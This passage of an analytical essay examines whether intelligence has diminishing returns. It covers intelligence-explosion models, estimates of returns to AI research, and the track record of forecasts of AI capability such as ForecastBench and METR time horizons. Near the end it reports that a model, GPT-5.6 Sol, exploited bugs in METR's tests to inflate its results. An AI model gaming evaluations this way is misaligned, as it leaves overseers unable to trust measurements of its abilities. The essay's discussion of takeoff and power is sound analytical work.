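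Slightly better solutions can bring much greater rewards in contests and repeated bets, but they bring only slightly greater rewards at a flat maximum. Branwen's examples are mostly competitive, such as horse races, investing and chess. The conditions that limit the forecaster's winnings would also limit an AI's, since small advantages compound only if opportunities keep coming and don't shrink as the AI grows richer. Branwen adds that people could run millions of copies of a human-level AI, which would change society even if no copy could solve a harder problem than a person can.

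The argument for weak AI needs all its premises, so refuting one defeats it. But this shows only that complexity theory doesn't rule out powerful AI, not how powerful AI will be. Branwen similarly concludes that anyone who wants to establish limits on how powerful AI can be needs a far more detailed analysis linking computation to performance and performance to consequences.

Branwen's broadest example is the brain. A mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. A cat doesn't seem 11 times as clever as a mouse, despite having 11 times as many neurons, so extra neurons apparently have diminishing returns. Yet humans have remade the planet and driven many species to extinction. But much of humans' power to do this came from language and from knowledge built up over thousands of generations. People with similar brains lived for most of prehistory without farms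 or cities. The example is therefore better evidence of what many minds can do over a long time than of what a somewhat larger mind could do alone.

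## What limited returns mean for an intelligence explosion

Humans built up their knowledge over thousands of generations, but an AI that could do AI research might improve itself within months. In 1965, I. J. Good, who also argued for using all free information, wrote that a machine much cleverer than any person could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

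People who worry about this usually make two claims: that AI can rapidly improve AI, and that a much smarter system would gain much more power over the world. Either could be true without the other. An AI could become superb at designing AI and still have to wait years for the results of a drug trial. The limits on returns to intelligence affect the two claims differently:

| Limit | When improving AI | When gaining power |
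|---|---|---|
| Too few data | Serious for huge training runs, minor for small experiments | Serious for wars, recessions and other events nobody can rerun |
| Changing conditions | Findings from small models may fail in large ones | People and rivals change their behaviour |
| Search over mistaken estimates | Developers may choose changes that only raise test scores | The best-looking plan may rest on an error |
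| Missing facts | Few, since developers can record what happens in their own computers | Many, such as other people's intentions |
| Chance and chaos | Repeated runs average out much of it | Long-range forecasts fail |

Most of these limits are weaker inside a computer than outside it. Evidence from elections and the weather is therefore more relevant to how much power an AI could gain than to how much it could improve itself.

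### Bostrom's equation

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described self-improvement with a short equation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) analyses the case where the system helps to improve itself. Optimisation power is then aI + b, where I is the system's intelligence, aI is its own contribution and b is outside researchers' contribution.

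If recalcitrance is a constant k, then

dI/dt = (aI + b)/k

Every gain in intelligence speeds up the next gain in proportion, so growth is exponential. But suppose recalcitrance also rises in a straight line with intelligence, as cI + d. Then

dI/dt = (aI + b)/(cI + d)

As I gets large, b and d become negligible and the rate approaches a/c. A system that is twice as intelligent does twice as much research, but each improvement is twice as hard, so intelligence grows by the same amount each year.

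Here are four cases in which optimisation power equals I and intelligence starts at 1:

| Recalcitrance | Intelligence at time t | t = 1 | t = 5 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/√I | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 4 | infinite at t = 2 | – |
| Constant | eᵗ | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| Rises as √I | (1 + t/2)² | 2.3 | 12 | 36 |
| Rises as I | 1 + t | 2 | 6 | 11 |

Even exponential growth needn't be explosive. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, as Thorstad (2022) notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most accounts of an intelligence explosion therefore assume faster-than-exponential growth, like the top row. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Nothing real becomes infinite, so such a model must fail at some point. Thorstad gives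 the example of a well-known 1960 model of world population, which used the same kind of growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

Bostrom gave no units for the quantities in the equation. The equation can sort possible futures by the shape of their growth curves, but it can't predict anything until someone measures recalcitrance.

### Benthall's four factors

Benthall argues that recalcitrance must be high for prediction, which is part of most intelligent work. A Bayesian forecaster combines a prior with data, so it can get better in only four ways:

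| Factor | Limit, according to Benthall |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | A perfect calculation |
| Speed of the calculation | The hardware |
| Prior | The system can't improve it intelligently |
| Data | No known limit, but the data must come from outside |

Benthall concludes that a system can't cause an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own algorithms. It would mainly need faster hardware and better data, which depend on its surroundings.

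The limits on accuracy and speed exist, but Benthall doesn't show that AI is close to them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. People made that progress, but it shows how much improvement was possible on the same hardware.

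Benthall's claim about the prior is true by definition for a perfect Bayesian reasoner, which already knows everything that follows from its beliefs and so can't learn anything by thinking. Real reasoners can learn this way. Suppose you have to bet on whether 8,633 is prime. A little over a quarter of numbers about that size that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 are prime, so that is a sensible first estimate. A few minutes of division lowers the estimate to zero without any new data. Benthall could call this a gain in accuracy, but then accuracy has far more room for improvement than the table suggests.

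A system can also prepare a prior for one problem by working on others, as TabPFN did with artificial tables. Its developers' knowledge of the world shaped those tables, so some of the improvement came from old data, but the system needed no new data about the problem at hand. Heuristics work like strong priors and can also carry experience from one problem to another. None of this can reveal the botanist's birthday. Benthall is right that thinking can't supply missing facts, but would be wrong to claim that a real system's starting assumptions can't be improved.

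Data matters most for AI research. Benthall says a system can't collect data purely by itself because it has to interact with the thing it is studying. But when an AI studies AI, that thing runs on computers, so an AI with access to enough of them can do its own experiments, which it couldn't do with elections. Benthall's argument is therefore much stronger against an AI predicting society than against one building a better AI.

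### Felten's chess analogy

Perhaps self-improvement is possible but pays badly. The computer scientist Edward Felten made this case in January 2018 on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. For more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, while the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line. Felten asks what would happen if designing machines were like chess. Intelligence would then grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

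dI/dt ∝ log I

If a machine's rate of improvement grew with the logarithm of its intelligence, a machine 1,000 times as intelligent as a baseline machine would have to become 1,000,000 times as intelligent as the baseline to double that rate. Over a time T, its intelligence would grow roughly as T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Felten finds it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like these, but doesn't claim to know.

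The weakness of this analogy is its choice of scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic: every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten. At the rate Thompson and colleagues measured, ten times the computing power multiplies the odds by about four. Returns therefore grow as the logarithm of computation when measured in Elo, but as computation to the power of about 0.6 when measured in odds. If research speed followed the odds, growth would still be slower than exponential but much faster than Felten's. Settling the question requires knowing how much faster a better AI does research, which neither scale measures.

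### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the missing quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further an AI improves itself by using the abilities it gained from earlier improvements. He illustrates it with a nuclear pile, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to.

Suppose one unit of improvement in AI leads to another k units, those lead to k² more, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k) units. With k = 0.5, the total is twice the original improvement, and with k = 0.9 it is ten times. If k is 1 or above, the total has no limit. So feedback too weak for an explosion could still greatly increase AI progress.

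Yudkowsky describes three possibilities:

- With k well below 1, self-improvement fizzles. If w units of work give a return of only log w, for example, 1,000 units return 6.91. Adding that return to the next round of work raises the result by less than 0.01.
- With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually. Robin Hanson, an economist, has suggested that the economy might then double every month to every year.
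- With k far above 1, the first AI to reach this point leaves everyone else behind.

The speed of growth also depends on the delay in each round. The first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because it depended on a small share of neutrons that arrived late. With the same k from immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. AI also has fast and slow feedback. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, concentrate on software because a company can put a better AI to work on research almost immediately, while better chips typically take years of manufacturing and construction.

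Yudkowsky's evidence that k could be large is that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the step before it. He admits that this is extremely oversimplified. It is also only indirect evidence about engineers, who may run out of easy improvements at a different point from natural selection.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs. In the 2000s, it produced less than one. Thorstad argues that this decline comes from the problem itself, so replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove it. He would give an intelligence explosion a very low probability without very strong evidence to the contrary.

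Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, yet chips kept improving exponentially because companies kept adding researchers and money. This history complicates the case both for and against an intelligence explosion. Human researchers are slow to train, but in an intelligence explosion, better AI would supply the extra researchers. Harder problems would prevent the explosion only if their difficulty grew faster than this workforce.

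Thorstad's other objection is that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. If nine tenths of an algorithm becomes instant and the rest doesn't change, the algorithm is only ten times faster. Research in which humans still have to do a tenth of the work has the same limit. But if that share falls to a hundredth, the limit rises to a hundredfold speed-up, so the pace of automation matters as much as the existence of a bottleneck.

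### Does each doubling pay for the next?

Economists now express Thorstad's first objection as a measurable quantity, r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles once. Software efficiency here means how much AI work a company gets from the same chips.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If r is 1.5, doubling the total research makes the AI workforce 2.8 times as productive. Doubling the total again requires twice as much research but takes 30% less time. If r is 0.5, the workforce becomes only 1.4 times as productive, and the next doubling takes about 40% longer. In Bostrom's terms, with intelligence measured by efficiency, recalcitrance is constant if r is 1 and rises linearly with intelligence if r is 0.5.

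When progress has been steady, one can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) does this for the computation needed to run AI models, and collects earlier estimates from Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*).

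| Estimate | Area | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most central values of r are above 1, but only one range lies entirely above 1. Chess, Felten's example, has the lowest. Using several of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if r stayed the same and nothing else slowed it.

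Tadepalli's figure for r is efficiency growth of 0.92 a year divided by research growth of 0.86, both on a logarithmic scale. The 0.92 pools four very different measurements. The one closest to the quantity in the model, based on falling prices for running open models, is 1.17, which would make r about 1.4. Another, counting only improvements that help at every scale of computation, is 0.09, which would make r about 0.1. Ho and Whitfill say the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and recommend experiments. For instance, a company could give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, and compare their progress.

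An r above 1 also doesn't determine how far the acceleration can go. In the simplest version of the model, with no duplicated work, software would have to become a million times as efficient before progress sped up tenfold at r = 1.2. At r = 1.9, a 130-fold improvement would be enough. The 700-fold gain in training efficiency since 2019 makes another 130-fold improvement plausible, but nobody knows whether a further million-fold improvement is possible.

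### Two conditions and a threshold

Tadepalli's model depends both on efficiency and on AI becoming able to do a growing share of research tasks, because otherwise the human part becomes the bottleneck. If AI does 90% of the tasks and extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another, unlimited AI labour raises research output only tenfold, as in Thorstad's example. Tadepalli's main assumption is that extra work on one task can partly make up for a shortfall on another, which raises the limit to about 370-fold. Getting near that limit still requires a large and efficient AI workforce, because without more efficient software, a more capable AI would only spread the same chips over more tasks.

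Tadepalli calls the two measures efficiency returns and capability returns, and both must exceed 1 for a lasting acceleration. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency returns and 3.45 for capability returns. In a simulation that varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both exceeded 1 in 49% of runs. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is growing accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than any other input.

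The high figure for capability depends on Tadepalli's debatable assumption that the time a task takes a skilled person determines whether AI can do it. But choosing which experiment to run may take an experienced researcher ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. Tadepalli also estimates the spread of task lengths from 96 tasks, most of them in software.

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the feedback is already strong enough. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They roughly estimate that making training 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. For progress to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must raise research effort by the same factor, or roughly 15% per point.

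Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high. If so, the true gain per point is even lower.

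But the 9% is an average, and the returns may have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those points would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues believe the returns are increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. The 9% is therefore decent evidence that no such acceleration had begun by the time of the survey, but poor evidence about 2027.

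### Do experiments become the bottleneck?

Neither r nor Tadepalli's model accounts for the computing power that researchers need for experiments. A million brilliant AI researchers sharing a few thousand chips might spend most of their time waiting for their experiments to run.

Economists often describe this with a formula in which two inputs can only partly replace each other. If research labour and computing power count equally today, and both start at 1, it is

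progress = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A more negative ρ means one input is a poorer substitute for the other. When ρ is negative, the labour term falls towards zero as labour grows without limit. With ρ = −0.2, progress can then become at most 2⁵ = 32 times faster. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives about 30 for this case. The limit is 4 with ρ = −0.5 and 1,024 with ρ = −0.1.

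So a modest change in a number that nobody has measured well turns a mild speed-up into an enormous one. Even if progress could speed up at most 30-fold, a year of today's progress could take 12 days, at least for a while. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether experiments must grow that much, since researchers can already predict some results for large models from small ones.

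Better judgment might also help researchers learn more from each experiment. A skilled researcher can notice that one well-designed test makes five others unnecessary. How much this helps depends on whether AI research is more like proving theorems or more like forecasting.

### Is AI research easy to check?

Parts of AI research are a lot like mathematics. An agent that rewrites a program to run faster can time the new version, confirm that the output is the same, and try thousands of versions overnight. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can quickly test which changes speed up their own progress, whereas biologists often must wait for slow and expensive results.

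Other parts depend more on judgment from little data. A new architecture may look good in a small model and fail in a large one. Large training runs can take three months or more, so a company can't test many ideas at full scale. It has to guess which ones to test, and an AI making that choice would have only a handful of results to learn from.

Tests on small models help with this choice, but they are proxies for how ideas perform in large ones. If the tests' errors are purely random, testing more ideas still helps. But if a few ideas work very well in small models and harm large ones, a wider search will tend to pick those ideas, which is the same problem as with the simulator that overrated strange wings.

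Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and show how that could lead to a spurt instead of an explosion. If a model's cost comes equally from two processes and AI can improve only one of them, even making that process free would only halve the total cost. Some improvements also have an obvious limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

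The evidence on judgment is mixed but moving in AI's favour. Anthropic compared its models' choices about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models from 2025 chose better than the humans in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64% by April 2026. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. Choosing a next step is also easier to test than choosing a research programme, where a mistake may not show up for a year.

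AI research is therefore probably a mixture of checkable work and expensive choices with slow feedback. As AI takes over the checkable work, those choices will make up more of what remains. If AI then learns to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, some of those choices will become checkable too.

### From intelligence to power

Suppose AI does improve itself quickly. It would still face the limits on Amodei's list, which affect both claims, but usually not equally:

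- **The speed of the outside world.** A training run takes months. Testing a drug in patients takes years, and building a factory can too.
- **The need for data.** An AI company can produce many of its own measurements. Nobody can rerun a country's economy with a different interest rate.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Chaos limits long-range forecasts of the weather more than it limits the average result of a training method.
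- **Constraints from people.** A company can start using its own model at once. Outside it, local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.
- **Physical law.** It limits how much computing a chip can do for its energy and how fast anyone can move materials.

These limits are a real objection to a takeoff in which an AI transforms the world within days, but a much weaker one to a transformation over 20 years.

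Felten points out that computing power has already grown about ten-billion-fold without fundamentally changing human existence. People want computation for benefits such as health or happiness, and using more of it to produce them has sharply diminishing returns. This is a fair warning against assuming that a large increase in ability will have an equally large impact. However, people had to decide what to do with those computers, and a very capable AI could take over much of that work.

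Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues more broadly that extra computation helps a great deal with well-structured problems such as chess or proving theorems, but that most important decisions involve people, markets and ecosystems. Heylighen argues that extra reasoning has diminishing returns in these decisions because reliable information is limited, and an agent can't learn about a world it hasn't observed, however much it improves itself.

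An agent can become powerful without removing every obstacle to its goals. Heylighen shows how hopeless perfect planning is by imagining an AI that tries to remove every obstacle to making paperclips. It replaces wood with metal to stop termites, but metal rusts, so it replaces the metal with concrete, which can rot. No computer could check all such possibilities. Governments and companies also plan badly by this standard, so a rival needs only to plan better than they do.

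Heylighen's point about observation applies more strongly to an isolated AI than to one in wide use. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* estimates that ChatGPT already had a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficient an AI would have to be to learn something useful about society from them. But conversations are a biased record, and they don't contain the results of experiments nobody has run.

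### Room above the human level

The same essay replies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that irreducible error would keep AI from meaningfully outperforming trained people at forecasting. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, accepts that irreducible error exists but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. It argues that humans didn't evolve to forecast as accurately as possible. In 1980, people might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, and in 2010 they might have thought the same of individual superforecasters, but better forecasters later surpassed both groups.

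This is a good reply to anyone who infers a limit from the current record, but it doesn't show how much room for improvement is left. Sprinters also keep breaking records, but by hundredths of a second. The AI Futures Project itself thinks the room for improvement in forecasting may not be very large, and expects more in other fields.

Its answer to the shortage of data is that AI could learn to use data more efficiently. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, while some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice. The comparison shows that learning to drive doesn't have to take 20 years. But the teenager has already spent about 16 years learning how objects and people move, so part of the difference comes from prior knowledge. AI can also draw on knowledge from other data, which is a reason to expect improvement but not to assume that a few hours of practice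 will always be enough.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) also argues that the limits on prediction needn't be close to human ability. In Tetlock's tournament, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants looking 100 days ahead. Better reasoning seems to have tripled how far ahead the superforecasters could usefully predict, even though both groups faced the same uncertain world. They may also have searched for more information, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

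Power doesn't always require accurate forecasts either. Nobody can reliably predict the next card in poker or the outcome of a battle, but good decisions still raise the chance of winning. A small advantage can grow over many decisions, as with the forecaster's bets. Power can also come from numbers, as Branwen argued about copies of a human-level AI. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches top researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. Such a workforce could be powerful even if making each member smarter had almost no further effect.

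Progress may also be very uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI optimise algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Narrow abilities could accelerate without broad ones, because only the narrow ones are needed for the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Software and mathematics might then advance rapidly while medicine and government progress slowly. Broad abilities could catch up suddenly if the narrow AI discovered, for example, a method for learning from much less data.

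Slow parts of the world don't necessarily make fast AI safer. Chan and colleagues give the example of an AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people still have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

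## What limited returns mean for AI capability forecasts

To prepare for an AI that designs viruses much faster than people can distribute vaccines, governments need a separate forecast for each AI ability. AI can keep getting better at writing code until nearly every attempt works, but chance and missing facts limit how accurately it can predict elections, and nobody knows where that limit is.

### Baselines and ceilings

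In October 2025 the best language model on ForecastBench was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, compare both scores with the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. They count 0 as the best possible score, so GPT-4.5 had made 60% of the possible improvement and the superforecasters 68%. In general,

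share of possible improvement = (baseline − score) / (baseline − best achievable score)

But a forecaster could score 0 only by knowing every outcome in advance. Suppose that chance and missing facts keep every forecaster at 0.07 or above, and that 30% of the questions resolve as yes. Always answering 30% would then score 0.21, which makes it a tougher baseline.

| Baseline | Best achievable score | GPT-4.5 | Superforecasters |
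|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 60% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 83% | 94% |
| 0.21 | 0 | 52% | 61% |
| 0.21 | 0.07 | 78% | 92% |

Measured from the first baseline, the superforecasters have either 32% or only 6% of the distance to the ceiling left to cover, depending on where the ceiling is set. The research group Epoch AI plots the results on ForecastBench's index, so readers could easily assume that AI can eventually reach 100%.

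The best language models' scores were improving by 0.016 a year. Bastani and colleagues extended this trend and found that it would reach the superforecasters' score of 0.081 in November 2026. Extended further, it would reach 0 about five years later, which would mean that AI knew the answer to every question in advance. Progress has to slow before then, but the trend doesn't show when.

### Fitting a curve before it bends

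Suppose an AI scores 28%, 34%, 40%, 46% and 52% on a yearly test. A straight line that rises by 6 points a year fits these scores exactly. But so, to the nearest whole number, do S-curves of the form

score = ceiling / (1 + e^−(a + b × year))

with a ceiling of 70% (a = −0.784, b = 0.364) or 100% (a = −1.184, b = 0.255).

| Year | Straight line | S-curve, ceiling 70% | S-curve, ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
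| 5 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 7 | 64 | 60 | 65 |
| 10 | 82 | 66 | 80 |
| 13 | 100 | 69 | 89 |
| 15 | 112 | 69 | 93 |

If the test has 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so even the year 7 result would hardly help to choose between the curves. The difference is obvious by year 10, but the forecast is no longer much use by then.

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, fits an exponential trend to the length of the tasks that AI can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of where growth will level off. METR had also seen no sign of growth slowing.

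Forecasters have to estimate the ceiling on accuracy from something other than the trend, and past cases sometimes make this possible. If 1,000 loan applicants had identical records and 30% defaulted, no method that uses only those records can be right about more than 70% of them. No two elections are exactly alike, so someone forecasting them can at best try several plausible ceilings and see how much the forecast changes.

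### From mathematics to hiring

Rapid progress in mathematics is a poor guide to progress in decisions made with little data, even if the same reasoning ability helps with both. Suppose an AI gets 40% of mathematics problems and 40% of hiring decisions wrong. Bad reasoning causes all its errors in mathematics but only 10 of the 40 percentage points in hiring, where the other 30 come from chance and from facts missing from the applicants' files. If each new model halves the errors that come from reasoning, the next one will get 20% of the mathematics problems wrong and 35% of the hiring decisions.

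| Model | Wrong in mathematics | Wrong in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 40% |
| Second | 20% | 35% |
| Third | 10% | 32.5% |
| Fourth | 5% | 31.3% |

Someone who extrapolated from the mathematics scores would expect the fourth model to get 95% of hiring decisions right, but it gets 69% right. The 30 points aren't completely fixed, though, because a more capable AI might ask each applicant for a work sample, which would supply some of the missing facts.

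METR found that the length of task AI can manage has grown exponentially in several fields besides software, at similar rates but from very different levels. It expects this length to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. AI agents also did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole and not only by automatic tests. The similar growth is some evidence that growth rates carry over between fields where a tester can score the work soon afterwards, but much weaker evidence about decisions such as hiring, where the result may take years to appear.

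### How well people have forecast AI

Forecasting AI is itself a task with little data. Companies release only a handful of leading models a year, and nobody can rerun the 2020s to see what else might have happened.

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that have known answers so far. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened in AI:

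| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so more. Both also expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture by 2024 than actually occurred, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The four AI results all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

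Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. As in the early M competitions, judgment and sophistication added less than one might hope. The choice of questions somewhat favored the simple rules, since many were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, but a no-change rule would have done terribly on the four AI questions.

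Surveys of AI researchers have been even less reliable. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes how Katja Grace asked 352 of them in 2016 when AI would outperform people at everything. The median answer was 2061 when she asked about every task and 2138 when she asked about every occupation. But the researchers did well on specific milestones over the next six years, with six arriving earlier than the median forecast and six later.

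But when Grace repeated the survey in 2022, nine milestones had already happened or were about to, and the respondents predicted all nine too late. They expected AI to become good enough at poker in 2027 to win the World Series of Poker, although it had reached that level in 2019. Alexander suspects that many respondents name a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. Between the two surveys, the median predicted date moved back by three years. In 2022 the respondents didn't expect AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals until 2037, but it was doing so by 2026.

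### The projected date of parity

The ForecastBench line did much better. Shortly before Bastani and colleagues published it in October 2025, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one to two. The line put the date at November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* repeated the calculation with newer models and got November 2026 again.

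| Questions | Date projected in October 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | June 2026 | AI matched superforecasters in May |
| Market | March 2026 | First system ranked above them by July |
| All | November 2026 | Several systems statistically indistinguishable by July |

This is a good result for a straight line, but the two standards of parity differ. The line gives the date when the best model's score should equal the superforecasters' score. A system that is still slightly behind can be statistically indistinguishable from them, so the July announcement could have come early even if progress was exactly on trend. The target was also fixed, because the superforecasters' forecasts all date from 2024. And because the interval was more than two years wide, missing by only four months was partly luck.

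The improvement also came partly from changes in how the models were used. The original trend line was based on models with basic prompts and no access to news, and Bastani and colleagues warned that this probably underestimated what AI could do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the top system in July breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts. Trends in technology often continue because developers find a new source of improvement as the old one runs out. Extending a trend line can therefore give accurate forecasts even when nobody knows what the next source will be, but the forecasts will fail without warning if there isn't one.

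### METR's trend in task length

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. METR times experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve to find the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. For GPT-5, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That is how long the tasks take experts, which indicates their difficulty for people, not how long the AI works.

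Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no built-in maximum. In March 2025 METR reported that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found that the doubling time depended heavily on where the line starts. Here is what each line predicts if we begin with Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of about 4.9 hours in November 2025:

| Line fitted to models since | Doubling time | Prediction for April 2026 | Prediction for November 2026 |
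|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 8 hours | 18 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 10 hours | 34 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 14 hours | 84 hours |

The choice of start year is again a trade-off between bias and variance. A line from 2019 uses the most models but is too slow if progress has sped up, while a line from 2024 follows the recent pace but uses few models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of about 17 hours in April 2026. That is above all three predictions, although its 95% interval, from 8.5 to 55 hours, includes two of them.

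The predictions for November are harder to check, because the test has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Cheating makes the results even less reliable. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model before it. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) adds that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

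A plateau on this test would therefore be weak evidence of a ceiling on the ability itself. The choice of tasks also affects the slope of the trend. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

The trend is most useful over short periods. When METR assessed the risks of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extended the trend by six months and asked whether an AI at that level could be dangerous. The three doubling times multiply the horizon by between 1.9 and 4.2 over six months, but by between 48 and about 5,000 over three years.

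### The AI 2027 model and its critics

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published a timelines model alongside its scenario *AI 2027*. The model used METR's trend to forecast when AI would outperform the best human programmers, and it gave substantial weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then add up to 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, at which point the horizon is infinite. If every doubling takes four months instead, the horizon is about 1,000 times longer after 40 months. After the first year, the horizon has grown 10.5-fold with shrinking doubling times and 8-fold with constant ones, a difference well within METR's margin of error.

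titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, argued that the case for this kind of growth was conceptually weak, that the curves fitted past data badly and that the model left out important variables. The modellers improved it, but titotal thought most of the objections still stood. They answered that it was the least bad model available and that publishing it exposed their assumptions to exactly this kind of criticism. Its successor, the AI Futures Model, represents AI research in more detail and has 33 parameters.

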